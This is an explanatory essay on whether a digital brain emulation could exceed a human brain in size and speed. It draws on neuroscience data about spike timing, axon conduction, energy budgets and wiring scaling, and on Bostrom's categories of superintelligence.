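# Could a digital brain be made larger and faster than a biological one, and would it be more intelligent?

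## What a digital brain is and why size and speed might matter

A digital brain is a model of a brain that runs on a computer. Scientists have built simple models that cover all the neurons, or nerve cells, in the brains of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, but nobody has built one that thinks as a person does. Such a brain would not be limited by the size of a skull or the speed at which living cells signal. For about thirty years, a few philosophers and computer scientists have argued that it could therefore be made larger and run faster than any biological brain. Some of them expect it to be more intelligent as a result, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

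### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels to other cells along a fibre called the axon, and the travel time is called the conduction delay. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to spike and others make it less likely, and synapses vary in strength. Experience changes these strengths and also creates and removes synapses. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and regard them as the main physical basis of learning.

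The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. The total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that a sample that small only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found, of five elderly women, put the average between 61 and 73 billion, and he could not clearly explain the difference.

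Synapses are even harder to count. A common round figure is 100 trillion, or a little over 1,000 for each neuron. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 5,000 for each of 100 billion neurons, or 500 trillion in total. By either estimate, synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one, so most of the work of enlarging a digital brain is adding synapses rather than neurons.

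### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, call a model a "simulation" if it produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, however it works inside. They call it an "emulation" if it produces those outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics as the original, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

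Their example is a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible one, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory trace, or report that there was none.

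The distinction between simulating and emulating a brain goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop and also defines the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. The state changes by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and the brain produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the brain if its states and outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until the two systems diverged, and no model could strictly meet this standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore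 suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

In these equations, t counts steps of brain time. The equations don't fix how long a computer spends on each step, so Sandberg and Bostrom can call an emulation successful when it behaves like the original "possibly with a speed difference". The speed-up is the number of seconds of brain activity that a computer simulates in one second of real time. At a speed-up of 10, a digital brain goes through ten seconds of activity in one real second. At a speed-up below 1, it runs slower than a living brain.

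How much must a model contain before it counts as an emulation at all? On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues give the criteria for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- it covers approximately all the neurons of the brain in question;
- its wiring follows an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, through which synapses;
- it reflects the diversity of cell types;
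- it represents each neuron by at least a point neuron, a simplified model neuron that has no spatial shape and consists of a few equations;
- it operates at the timescale of spikes.

The threshold for a "whole" brain is 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume on the website, but only 90 per cent of the neurons in the full report. A model that meets either set of criteria may still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative measure of how well the model's predictions match the living brain.

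The list omits plasticity, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation without ever learning anything. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay for general readers, says that any viable emulation also needs wiring that changes with activity, certain cells other than neurons, and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model has the whole set. This stricter standard seems right for judging intelligence, because a mind that couldn't form new memories would be badly handicapped however many neurons it had.

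### Four ways to exceed a human brain

Suppose somebody has a working emulation of one person's brain and plenty of spare computing power. They could enlarge the brain by adding neurons and synapses, run it faster, or run many copies of it side by side at normal speed. They could instead improve the brain's organisation: how its areas connect, the rules by which its synapses change, and what it pays attention to.

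These are easy to confuse, since all of them except the last use more hardware. Two copies of a weak chess player have twice as many neurons between them but will probably not play much better chess. The same weak player running ten times faster has ten times as long to think about each move, which should help a good deal in a game with a clock but less in a position the player does not understand.

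Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) names some of these outcomes. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is far better. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would presumably still not prove a theorem. Copies of a digital brain belong in his third category, collective superintelligence, which covers systems of many smaller minds.

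*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to that chapter, compares all this to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The guide also points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Quality can't be multiplied in this way, because nobody knows what thinking ten times better would mean.

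Extra neurons do not belong to any one form of superintelligence. They might improve a brain's thinking, let it hold more things in mind at once, or make no difference, and we need evidence to tell which. Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast enough mind, for example, would have time to design a better one.

### The advantages on the lists

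*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which Bostrom first wrote in 1997, argued that once a machine reached human level, faster processors alone would make it think faster. A few doublings in speed would lead to "weak superintelligence", meaning roughly human abilities at much greater speed. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom applied this to an upload, a particular person's brain copied into software. At first, an upload would be functionally identical to the original brain but faster, which requires only a better computer. Only a later change to its architecture might give "strong superintelligence", which is better as well as faster.

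Bostrom also considered whales and dolphins, which have much larger cortices than people but show no sign of human-level language or abstract understanding. He conceded that a large cortex is apparently not sufficient for human intelligence. He guessed that something fairly simple makes the difference, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, or more likely a structural development that other animals lack. He may well be right, but the number of neurons would then be one of several factors in intelligence.

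In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom mainly consider whether anyone could build an ordinary digital mind, and say little about superior ones. They start from the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute any function that a physical system computes. If a brain's activity is such a function, a computer can in principle produce it. They add that this does not show the computation to be feasible. Feasibility depends on scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect large-scale ones only in bulk. An engineer can predict the light of a laser without following every atom because a laser has this property, but nobody can do the same for a turbulent fluid. If the brain has scale separation at some level, such as the synapse, a model can leave out the detail below it. If the brain has it at no level,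 whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, participants put the likely level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each cell.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, turned to what a digital mind could do with better hardware, and he sorted the gains into serial power on one side and parallel power and memory on the other. Serial power is the capacity to take steps one after another more quickly. Even a small edge accumulates: a mind that runs 10 per cent faster gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. The difficulty is that computers have lately grown mostly by adding processors that work in parallel, and these do not automatically give speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, then n processors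 make it faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 95 per cent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it about 20 times faster, and a million processors hardly improve on that. But more processors can handle a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that for a mind this could mean something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought at once and more considerations in each decision. He bases this on evidence that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. The inference is loose, because evolution had already organised those brains, and adding neurons to one artificially may not have the same effect.

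Bostrom's fullest list is in the 2014 book, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. The hardware advantages are these:

- Faster elements. Neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second, against some two billion cycles for a microprocessor.
- Faster communication. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, and optical links carry signals at the speed of light.
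- More elements. The skull and the energy supply restrict a brain's neurons, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.
- More storage. People hold four or five chunks of information in working memory. A machine with room for more might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work through piece by piece.
- Reliability, lifespan and senses. Transistors make fewer errors than neurons and do not tire, and a machine can take input from millions of extra sensors.

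Most of these comparisons are between parts rather than whole minds, and a computer needs many cycles to work out what one neuron does. Bostrom's own calculation about communication also supports the size argument less than one might expect. He calculates that for any two points in a brain to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, or 110 litres. Zanichelli and colleagues put the human brain at 1 to 1.5 litres, so the fastest axons would permit a brain some seventy times larger than ours. If something limits human brains to their present size, it must be slower axons or a different constraint.

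On the software side, Bostrom lists easy editing, quick copying, common goals among copies, memory sharing, and new specialised modules for subjects such as engineering. He does not expect the earliest emulations to have all of these. Memory sharing, for example, needs a standard format that scanned brains would lack. He mentions a larger brain under editing, where he says one could easily use an emulation to try out what happens "if one adds more neurons in a particular cortical area". The result of such an experiment is still unknown.

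### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for a superior digital brain looks like this:

1. Biology limits how large a brain can be and how fast it can run.
2. A computer could run a brain's functional organisation, the pattern of causes by which the brain turns inputs and memories into behaviour.
3. A computer could run it faster than a living brain does.
4. A computer could run a larger brain than any living one.
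5. More speed makes a mind more capable.
6. More neurons make a mind more capable.

Premise 1 is about physiology, premises 2, 3 and 4 are about engineering, and premises 5 and 6 are about intelligence. Together they make two arguments, which share premises 1 and 2. The argument from speed also depends on premises 3 and 5, and the argument from size on premises 4 and 6.

Premise 2 assumes a good deal, because a brain emulation can succeed at different levels. Sandberg and Bostrom define a "functional brain emulation" as one that need only produce a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of a waking brain. A "species generic" emulation has the full range of human behaviour and the full capacity to learn. A computer can run a model with 86 billion neurons that reaches neither level, and a model at the functional level may still lack a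 working mind whose intelligence anyone could measure. More hardware alone will not raise a model to a higher level. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the survey's short summary, identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms.

Premise 4 also requires more than premise 3 does. An engineer can speed up an emulation by computing the same rule f in less time. To enlarge the brain, someone has to write a new rule for a state with more neurons, and there is no original to copy it from. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation requires little understanding of how the brain works as a whole, only of its parts, their connections and the local rules by which they change. This is plausible for a copy of an existing brain, but the argument does not carry over to a brain that has never existed.

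Whether premises 5 and 6 are true depends largely on what "capable" means. Sotala adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Many environments have deadlines, so on this definition speed is part of intelligence, and premise 5 is almost certainly true to some degree. Someone who defines intelligence by the hardest idea a mind could reach given unlimited time will think that speed adds nothing to it, but could still accept premise 6.

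Size and speed might not both increase intelligence. If extra neurons bring no benefit but speed does, the best available digital brain would be a faster version of the person it came from, with the same blind spots. A huge brain running at a hundredth of normal speed could be more intelligent than a smaller, faster one if neuron count matters a lot and speed matters little.

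## What limits how fast neurons signal and form connections

The argument for a faster digital brain starts from the claim that living neurons are slow, and how slow they are depends on the process being measured. A spike lasts about a millisecond, a signal can take fifty milliseconds to cross the brain, and a new memory may take years to become stable. Some of these times follow from the physics of cells and would not limit a computer, while others may exist because a faster brain would work worse.

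### One signal, step by step

A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane. Each arriving signal shifts this voltage a little, and the shift then leaks away. The neuron spikes if enough shifts arrive close together to raise the voltage to a threshold. The membrane's time constant, τ, is the time a shift takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, recorded from 92 human "fast-spiking" neurons, which inhibit other neurons. The neurons were in slices of cortex that surgeons removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours, and their time constants averaged 10 milliseconds.

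In the simplest model of a leaky neuron, a steady input that would eventually lift the voltage to k times the threshold reaches the threshold after

t = τ ln(k / (k − 1)).

With τ at 10 milliseconds, an input at twice the minimum strength needed to trigger a spike (k = 2) produces one after 7 milliseconds. An input at ten times the minimum takes 1 millisecond, and one just above it (k = 1.05) takes 30 milliseconds. A neuron therefore often takes longer to add up its inputs than to produce the spike, which lasted only 0.27 milliseconds in the fast-spiking cells.

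After a neuron fires, its sodium channels, the pores that let in the current behind the spike, shut and need a millisecond or more to reset. During this refractory period, the neuron cannot fire again. In *Human brain local field potential recordings*, a dataset from people performing language and eye-tracking tasks, one neuron fired 9,543 spikes, fewer than 0.56 per cent of them within the refractory period. Most came more than 3 milliseconds after the previous spike.

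A spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it opens calcium channels. The calcium triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the receiving neuron. Transmission across the synapse takes between half a millisecond and a few milliseconds, and it often fails. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, assumed that half of all spikes arriving at a synapse trigger no transmitter release.

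Excluding travel time along the axon, a signal takes between about 2 milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next. Travel along the axon can add almost nothing to this, or more than all the other delays combined.

### Crossing the brain

A spike travels along an axon because current from the spiking stretch flows ahead inside the fibre and sets off the next stretch. A thicker fibre has less internal resistance, so the current reaches further. Many axons also have myelin, a fatty sheath that insulates the fibre except at regular gaps, and in these the spike regenerates only at the gaps. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* (Desai-Chowdhry, Brummer and Savage, 2022) gives the standard rules that speed is proportional to diameter in axons with myelin and to the square root of diameter in axons without it. Quadrupling the diameter therefore makes a fibre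 four times as fast with myelin but only twice as fast without it.

Doubling the speed of a nerve fibre's signals requires twice the diameter with myelin and four times the diameter without. Volume per millimetre grows with the square of the diameter, so the fibre takes up four times as much space with myelin and sixteen times as much without. Desai-Chowdhry and colleagues compared the branching of real neurons, from insects to whales, with designs that would save time or energy. Axons mostly fitted the time-saving design, and dendrites, which receive signals, fitted the energy-saving one.

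How thick are the long fibres in a human brain? Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, measured them under an electron microscope in three donated brains. Diameters ran from 0.16 to 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and in most samples the average was below 1. The longest fibres within the cortex reach about 15 centimetres. In the peripheral nerves of cats, a fibre 10 micrometres thick carries spikes at about 50 metres a second, and scaling down in proportion gives rough delays for a human brain:

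| Fibre | Approximate speed | Time to cover 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Myelinated, 9 micrometres (the thickest in the sample) | 45 m/s | 3 ms |
| Myelinated, 0.6 micrometres (typical) | 3 m/s | 50 ms |
| Unmyelinated | under 1 m/s | over 150 ms |

The first row may overstate the brain's speed. The fastest speed that Liewald and colleagues cite for a monkey's cortical axons is 27 metres a second, which gives a travel time of between 5 and 6 milliseconds. The unmyelinated fibres in the last row matter less in people than in other animals. They make up around 30 per cent of the fibres in parts of the tract connecting the hemispheres in rats, cats and macaques, but usually less than 5 per cent in the one well-preserved human brain for which there are counts.

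The middle row describes most long-distance signalling. Over typical fibres, a signal between distant brain areas and its reply take about a tenth of a second in total. Bostrom's calculation, which allowed a brain of 110 litres, assumed axons forty times faster than these. Making all the fibres thick would not make his calculation hold, because the thicker fibres would enlarge the brain.

Slow fibres may have some benefits. Liewald and colleagues note that a neuron whose inputs arrive over fibres of different speeds can recognise a pattern spread out in time, because early signals on slow fibres and late signals on fast ones reach it together. A wider range of delays would let it recognise longer patterns, which might help a listener to tell a "b" from a "p". One of the team, Robert Miller, had proposed that the left hemisphere handles speech partly because its fibres are slower on average.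 The measurements don't settle this, since one of the three brains had thicker fibres on the right in the relevant tract and the other two showed no difference. Running a whole digital brain faster would shorten every delay in proportion and preserve the patterns, but removing the delays could destroy them.

### Why axons cannot be much thinner

Because thick axons take up room, a brain might instead pack in more axons by making them very thin, but random openings of ion channels limit how thin they can be. Sodium channels and the other ion channels in an axon open and close at random because of the motion of molecules, and a change in voltage only alters the odds. The current from one chance opening has little effect on the voltage in a thick axon but shifts it much further in a very thin one, where it can open neighbouring channels and start a spike without a signal from the neuron.

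Faisal, White and Laughlin (2005), in *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring*, simulated this noise channel by channel in a rat's cortical axon and a squid's axon. According to the BioNumbers entry *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, which quotes the result, false spikes became significant, at more than one every 50 seconds, once the diameter fell to between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres. Below that, their rate rose exponentially. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, put the diameter at which false spikes disrupt communication at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres.

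That is very close to what brains use. The fine branches that connect neighbouring neurons in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres, and the parallel fibres of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, average 0.2. In the 2007 simulations, a squid-type axon of 0.2 micrometres produced about one false spike a second and blurred the timing of real ones. The spread in arrival times grew from 0.38 milliseconds where the spike began to about 0.6 after only 2 millimetres, so a receiving neuron could not usefully distinguish arrivals less than 2 or 3 milliseconds apart. The information carried fell from about 3.5 to 2.6 bits per spike. Real spikes almost never failed, though, and axons above 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

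These results come from models, because axons this thin are very hard to record from, but the limit held for two very different animals at very different temperatures, and it matches the thinnest axons that anatomists find. It is about as close to a hard physical limit as anything in the physiology of neurons. Evolution could not remove it without replacing the ion channel, but it would apply to software only if someone chose to simulate ion channels.

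### Fast peaks and low averages

A refractory period of a millisecond or two allows several hundred spikes a second, and some neurons come close to that limit. Wang and colleagues injected increasingly strong currents in half-second pulses until the spikes became too small to count. Human fast-spiking neurons reached an average of 338 spikes a second over the half-second and 453 at their fastest, and one cell briefly reached 856. Bostrom's peak rate of 200 is too low for these cells. However, they are a minority, and injected current drove them to these rates. Lennie notes that cortical neurons in monkeys performing tasks can reach 100 spikes a second for short periods.

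Ordinary firing rates are far lower. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 2 spikes a second across 1,854 recordings of single neurons or small clusters, taken from people with implanted electrodes as they navigated a virtual environment. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, a review, gives typical averages of 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second for human cortex, although some studies report 4 to 7. Even these figures may be too high, because an experimenter who advances an electrode until it picks up spikes will tend to find the busy neurons. Some neuroscientists suspect that over 90 per cent of cortical neurons are nearly silent.

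Energy explains much of this. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up the cost of signalling in rodents, mostly the cost of pumping ions back to where they were before each signal. They predicted that an economical brain would have no more than 15 per cent of its neurons active at once. Lennie did the sum for people, whose larger neurons pay 3.3 times as much for each spike, in four steps:

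- The human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, every minute.
- About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, goes on pumping ions.
- Merely keeping neurons and their supporting cells charged takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
- Restoring the ions after one spike, including its effects at thousands of synapses, takes 2.2 × 10⁹.

With 19 billion cortical neurons and 60 seconds in a minute, the affordable rate is

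3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes a second,

or one spike from each neuron every six seconds. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. If neurons used 10 per cent less energy at rest, the sustainable rate would rise by a third. When Lennie changed several assumptions so that spikes used less energy, the rate rose to 0.94. His estimate also predates the finding that mammalian spikes are more efficient than once assumed. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, explain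 that early estimates relied on data from squid axons, which take in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium per spike. Mammalian cortical neurons take in only 24 per cent more than the minimum. Correcting for this cut the spikes' estimated share of signalling energy from 47 to 21 per cent and raised the receiving synapses' share to 50 per cent. The same correction raises Lennie's rate only to about 0.2, because most of the energy needed for a spike is used at the synapses. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends the estimate to the whole brain and gets 0.29, but it relies on Lennie's figure and so can't confirm it.

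Limited energy therefore keeps the average firing rate to a few spikes a second at most, and probably lower. More energy would not necessarily make the brain think faster, because a neuron that fires once every six seconds on average can still respond within milliseconds when the right input arrives, and its silence also carries information to the receiving neurons. If every neuron in a digital brain fired at its peak rate, the result would probably resemble an epileptic seizure more than fast thinking.

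### A hundred steps

What can a brain do with parts this slow? Feldman and Ballard (1982), in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, drew a conclusion that became known as the 100-step argument. People recognise a picture or a word in around half a second. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to collect its inputs and pass on a result, there is time for

500 ms / 5 ms = 100

steps in sequence. Artificial intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for easier tasks, so the brain could not be running anything like them.

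Later experiments tightened the constraint. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each one contained an animal. Electrical activity at the scalp differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds. By Feldman and Ballard's count, that is enough time for 30 steps, some of which occur in the retina.

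The usual reply is that the brain compensates for slow neurons by using many of them in parallel. Feldman and Ballard made this argument themselves, because they wanted to promote models with many simple units working at once. Each step can involve billions of neurons. If 100 trillion synapses each pass on one signal a second, the brain handles 50 trillion signals in the half-second it takes to recognise a picture.

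A slow brain can be very good at problems that split into many parts. Parallelism helps much less when each step needs the result of the one before, as in mental arithmetic or a long proof, which is another example of Amdahl's law. The 100-step limit doesn't apply to slow thought, since an hour of work on a problem allows 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds. A faster digital brain should gain most on problems like these, which people can already solve but only slowly.

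### How quickly connections grow

Learning is slower than signalling because it changes the brain's physical structure. An existing synapse can strengthen within minutes, but making the change last takes hours and new proteins. New synapses can also begin to form quickly. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*, trained mice to reach for food and saw new spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit, within an hour. Most new spines soon disappear, but training helped some survive.

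Long connections form slowly. A cut nerve in a person's arm regrows at roughly a millimetre a day, because the cell has to make new material and carry it to the tip. At that rate, a 15-centimetre fibre would take five months to grow. In the adult brain and spinal cord, severed long fibres hardly regrow. Adults therefore learn mostly by adjusting synapses between neurons whose axons already pass near each other.

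Toddlers have more synapses than adults, so a higher number of synapses can't be what makes adults more capable. Children start with a surplus and lose it through a process called pruning. Huttenlocher and Dabholkar (1997), in *Regional differences in synaptogenesis in human cerebral cortex*, counted synapses in brains from people of different ages. Density peaked at about three months in the hearing area and after 15 months in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. Pruning ended by the age of 12 in the hearing area but continued into mid-adolescence in the prefrontal cortex. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, found two to three times as many synaptic spines in childhood as in adulthood, with pruning that lasted through the twenties.

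It is less clear how much the wiring of the adult brain changes. In 2002 two teams each tracked individual dendritic spines in living mice for weeks and reached different answers. *Long-term dendritic spine stability in the adult cortex* (Grutzendler, Kasthuri and Gan) found that 96 per cent of spines survived a month. *Long-term in vivo imaging of experience-dependent synaptic plasticity in adult cortex* (Trachtenberg, Chen and colleagues) found a stable population alongside many spines that appeared and disappeared within days. The teams looked at different areas of cortex. The first also thinned the skull, while the second replaced part of it with glass, which may disturb the tissue. Under either result, many synapses last long enough to hold old memories.

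Whether adult brains add whole neurons is more disputed. Spalding, Bergmann and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Hippocampal Neurogenesis in Adult Humans*, dated cells by the radioactive carbon that nuclear bomb tests had left in their DNA, and estimated that each hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories, gains 700 neurons a day. Sorrells, Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *Human hippocampal neurogenesis drops sharply in children to undetectable levels in adults*, looked for young neurons under the microscope and found none in adults. Critics replied that the chemical marks of young neurons fade quickly after death. Dumitru, Paterlini and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus*, used gene activity to identify dividing precursor cells in adults, with wide variation between people. This makes some adult growth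 more likely, but the amount is tiny. Even 1,400 neurons a day across both hippocampi for fifty years comes to about 25 million, or 0.03 per cent of the brain's 86 billion, before subtracting those that die. The cortex seems to gain practically no neurons after birth.

### Slowness that may protect

Building fibres and making proteins take time for physical reasons. Physical limits less clearly explain sensitive periods, the stretches of early life when experience shapes a brain area most strongly. Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure in kittens*, found that closing one eye for three or four days in a kitten's fourth or fifth week removed most of that eye's influence over the visual cortex. After about three months, closure had no such effect. Pizzorusso, Medini and colleagues (2002), in *Reactivation of ocular dominance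 plasticity in the adult visual cortex*, restored this sensitivity in adult rats by dissolving part of the molecular mesh around neurons. The mesh had been restricting a change that the adult brain could still make, presumably because rewiring working vision would do an animal more harm than good.

Memory has a similar delay. Damage to the hippocampus often wipes out recent memories and spares old ones, which suggests that memories come to depend less on it over months or years, a process called consolidation. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that the cortex has to learn slowly. They trained an artificial network on facts about birds and fish, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. The network learned quickly when they trained it on the penguin alone, but it began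 to make mistakes about the other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, it learned more slowly and retained what it had learned before. They proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences immediately and gradually replays them to the cortex, mixed with older material.

The network was very small, and the theory does not explain why consolidation should take years rather than weeks. But it does show that two ways of speeding up a digital brain's learning would have different effects. If the whole brain ran 1,000 times faster, a memory that takes a year to consolidate would take about nine hours, with the same number of replays. If instead each synapse changed by larger amounts while everything else kept its old pace, learning about the penguin would disrupt what the network had already learned about other birds.

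## What limits the number of neurons in a biological brain

A brain can compensate for slow neurons by using more of them in parallel, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. But a neuron is useful only if it connects to others, and the space those connections take up grows faster than the number of neurons. A larger brain also needs more food and blood, and it takes longer to grow up. Some of these constraints follow from geometry and physics and would apply to any brain made of cells, while others come from how mammals develop and live.

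### Why every neuron cannot connect to every other

If each of n neurons sends a connection to all the others, the network has n(n − 1) connections, which is almost exactly n². Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, lists 71 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a person. Full connection would therefore require

- (7.1 × 10⁷)² ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ connections in a mouse;
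- (8.6 × 10¹⁰)² ≈ 7.4 × 10²¹ connections in a person.

The person has 1,200 times as many neurons but would need 1.5 million times as many connections.

A rough sum shows how much room they would take. Suppose every connection is a separate axon 0.3 micrometres thick, the average for fine branches in the cortex, with a cross-section, a, of about 0.07 square micrometres. Suppose also that each axon is as long as the brain is wide, L. The wiring then has a volume of n²aL, and it must fit into a cube of volume L³, so

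L = n√a.

By this estimate, a fully connected mouse brain would be 19 metres wide and a fully connected human brain 23 kilometres wide. These widths are overestimates, because one axon can branch to reach many neurons and most axons need not cross the whole brain. But even if they are a hundred times too large, a fully connected human brain would be more than 200 metres wide.

Real brains have only a tiny fraction of these connections. A human brain has 100 trillion synapses, about one for every 74 million that full connection would require. Neurons that aren't directly connected can still communicate through intermediate neurons. If each neuron connects to 1,000 others, its signals can reach a million neurons in two steps, a billion in three and, in principle, the whole brain in four. Neighbouring neurons share many of their connections, so a brain with only local wiring would need far more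 steps, but a few long-distance connections reduce the number again.

Brains also save connections by grouping neurons into modules, with dense wiring inside each module and sparse wiring between them. A million fully connected neurons need a trillion connections. If they form 1,000 modules of 1,000 neurons, full connection within each module takes only a billion, and one connection from each module to every other adds a million. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal between any two modules crosses about two synapses on average. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, concludes that the proportion of neurons each one connects to falls with the cube root of the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies. In a cortex with 1,000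 times as much grey matter, each neuron would connect to a tenth as large a proportion of the others. He calculates that the number of steps across the network nevertheless stays at around two in mammals of all sizes.

Larger brains have more distinct areas, and their two hemispheres differ more in what they do. Biologists long took this specialisation as a sign of intelligence. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Changizi argues that it is mostly a way of coping with the difficulty of connecting more neurons. If he is right, a larger brain can be more specialised without being more intelligent.

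### How wiring outgrows the cells it connects

Grey matter contains cell bodies, synapses and short local fibres. White matter consists mainly of long axons wrapped in myelin. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, found that white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger, because distant areas need longer fibres to communicate.

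Geometry alone would make white matter grow faster than grey matter. Suppose a brain doubles in width, and each cubic millimetre of grey matter still sends out the same number of long fibres of the same thickness. The brain has eight times as much grey matter and eight times as many fibres, each twice as long, so it needs sixteen times as much white matter. In general, the volume of white matter would grow as the volume of grey matter to the power 4/3.

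In actual brains, white matter increases less steeply with grey matter than that. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) reports an exponent of 1.16, and *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) reports 1.10 for 14 species of primate. With these exponents, a brain with eight times as much grey matter has ten or eleven times as much white matter, rather than sixteen. This suggests that larger brains limit their use of long connections.

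Ardesch and colleagues looked for this economy directly in species whose cerebrum, the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem, varied 350-fold in size. The smallest animal was the Senegal galago, a nocturnal primate that weighs a few hundred grams. They divided the cortex of each hemisphere into 50 regions and traced the fibres between them with diffusion MRI, a scan that infers the direction of axons from how water moves through tissue.

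| | Galago | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the cerebrum | 2.6 cm³ | 905 cm³ |
| White matter as a share of the cerebrum | 37% | 48% |
| Pairs of regions with a direct connection | 52% | 31–37% (range for great apes, including humans) |
| Connections longer than a fifth of the brain's length | 63% | 40% |
| Cortical surface per cm² of the tract joining the hemispheres | 90 cm² | 211 cm² |

Wiring thus takes up a larger share of the human brain's volume, yet the brain is less connected. The lost connections are mainly long ones. The larger brains also had more clustered local wiring and greater differences between the two hemispheres.

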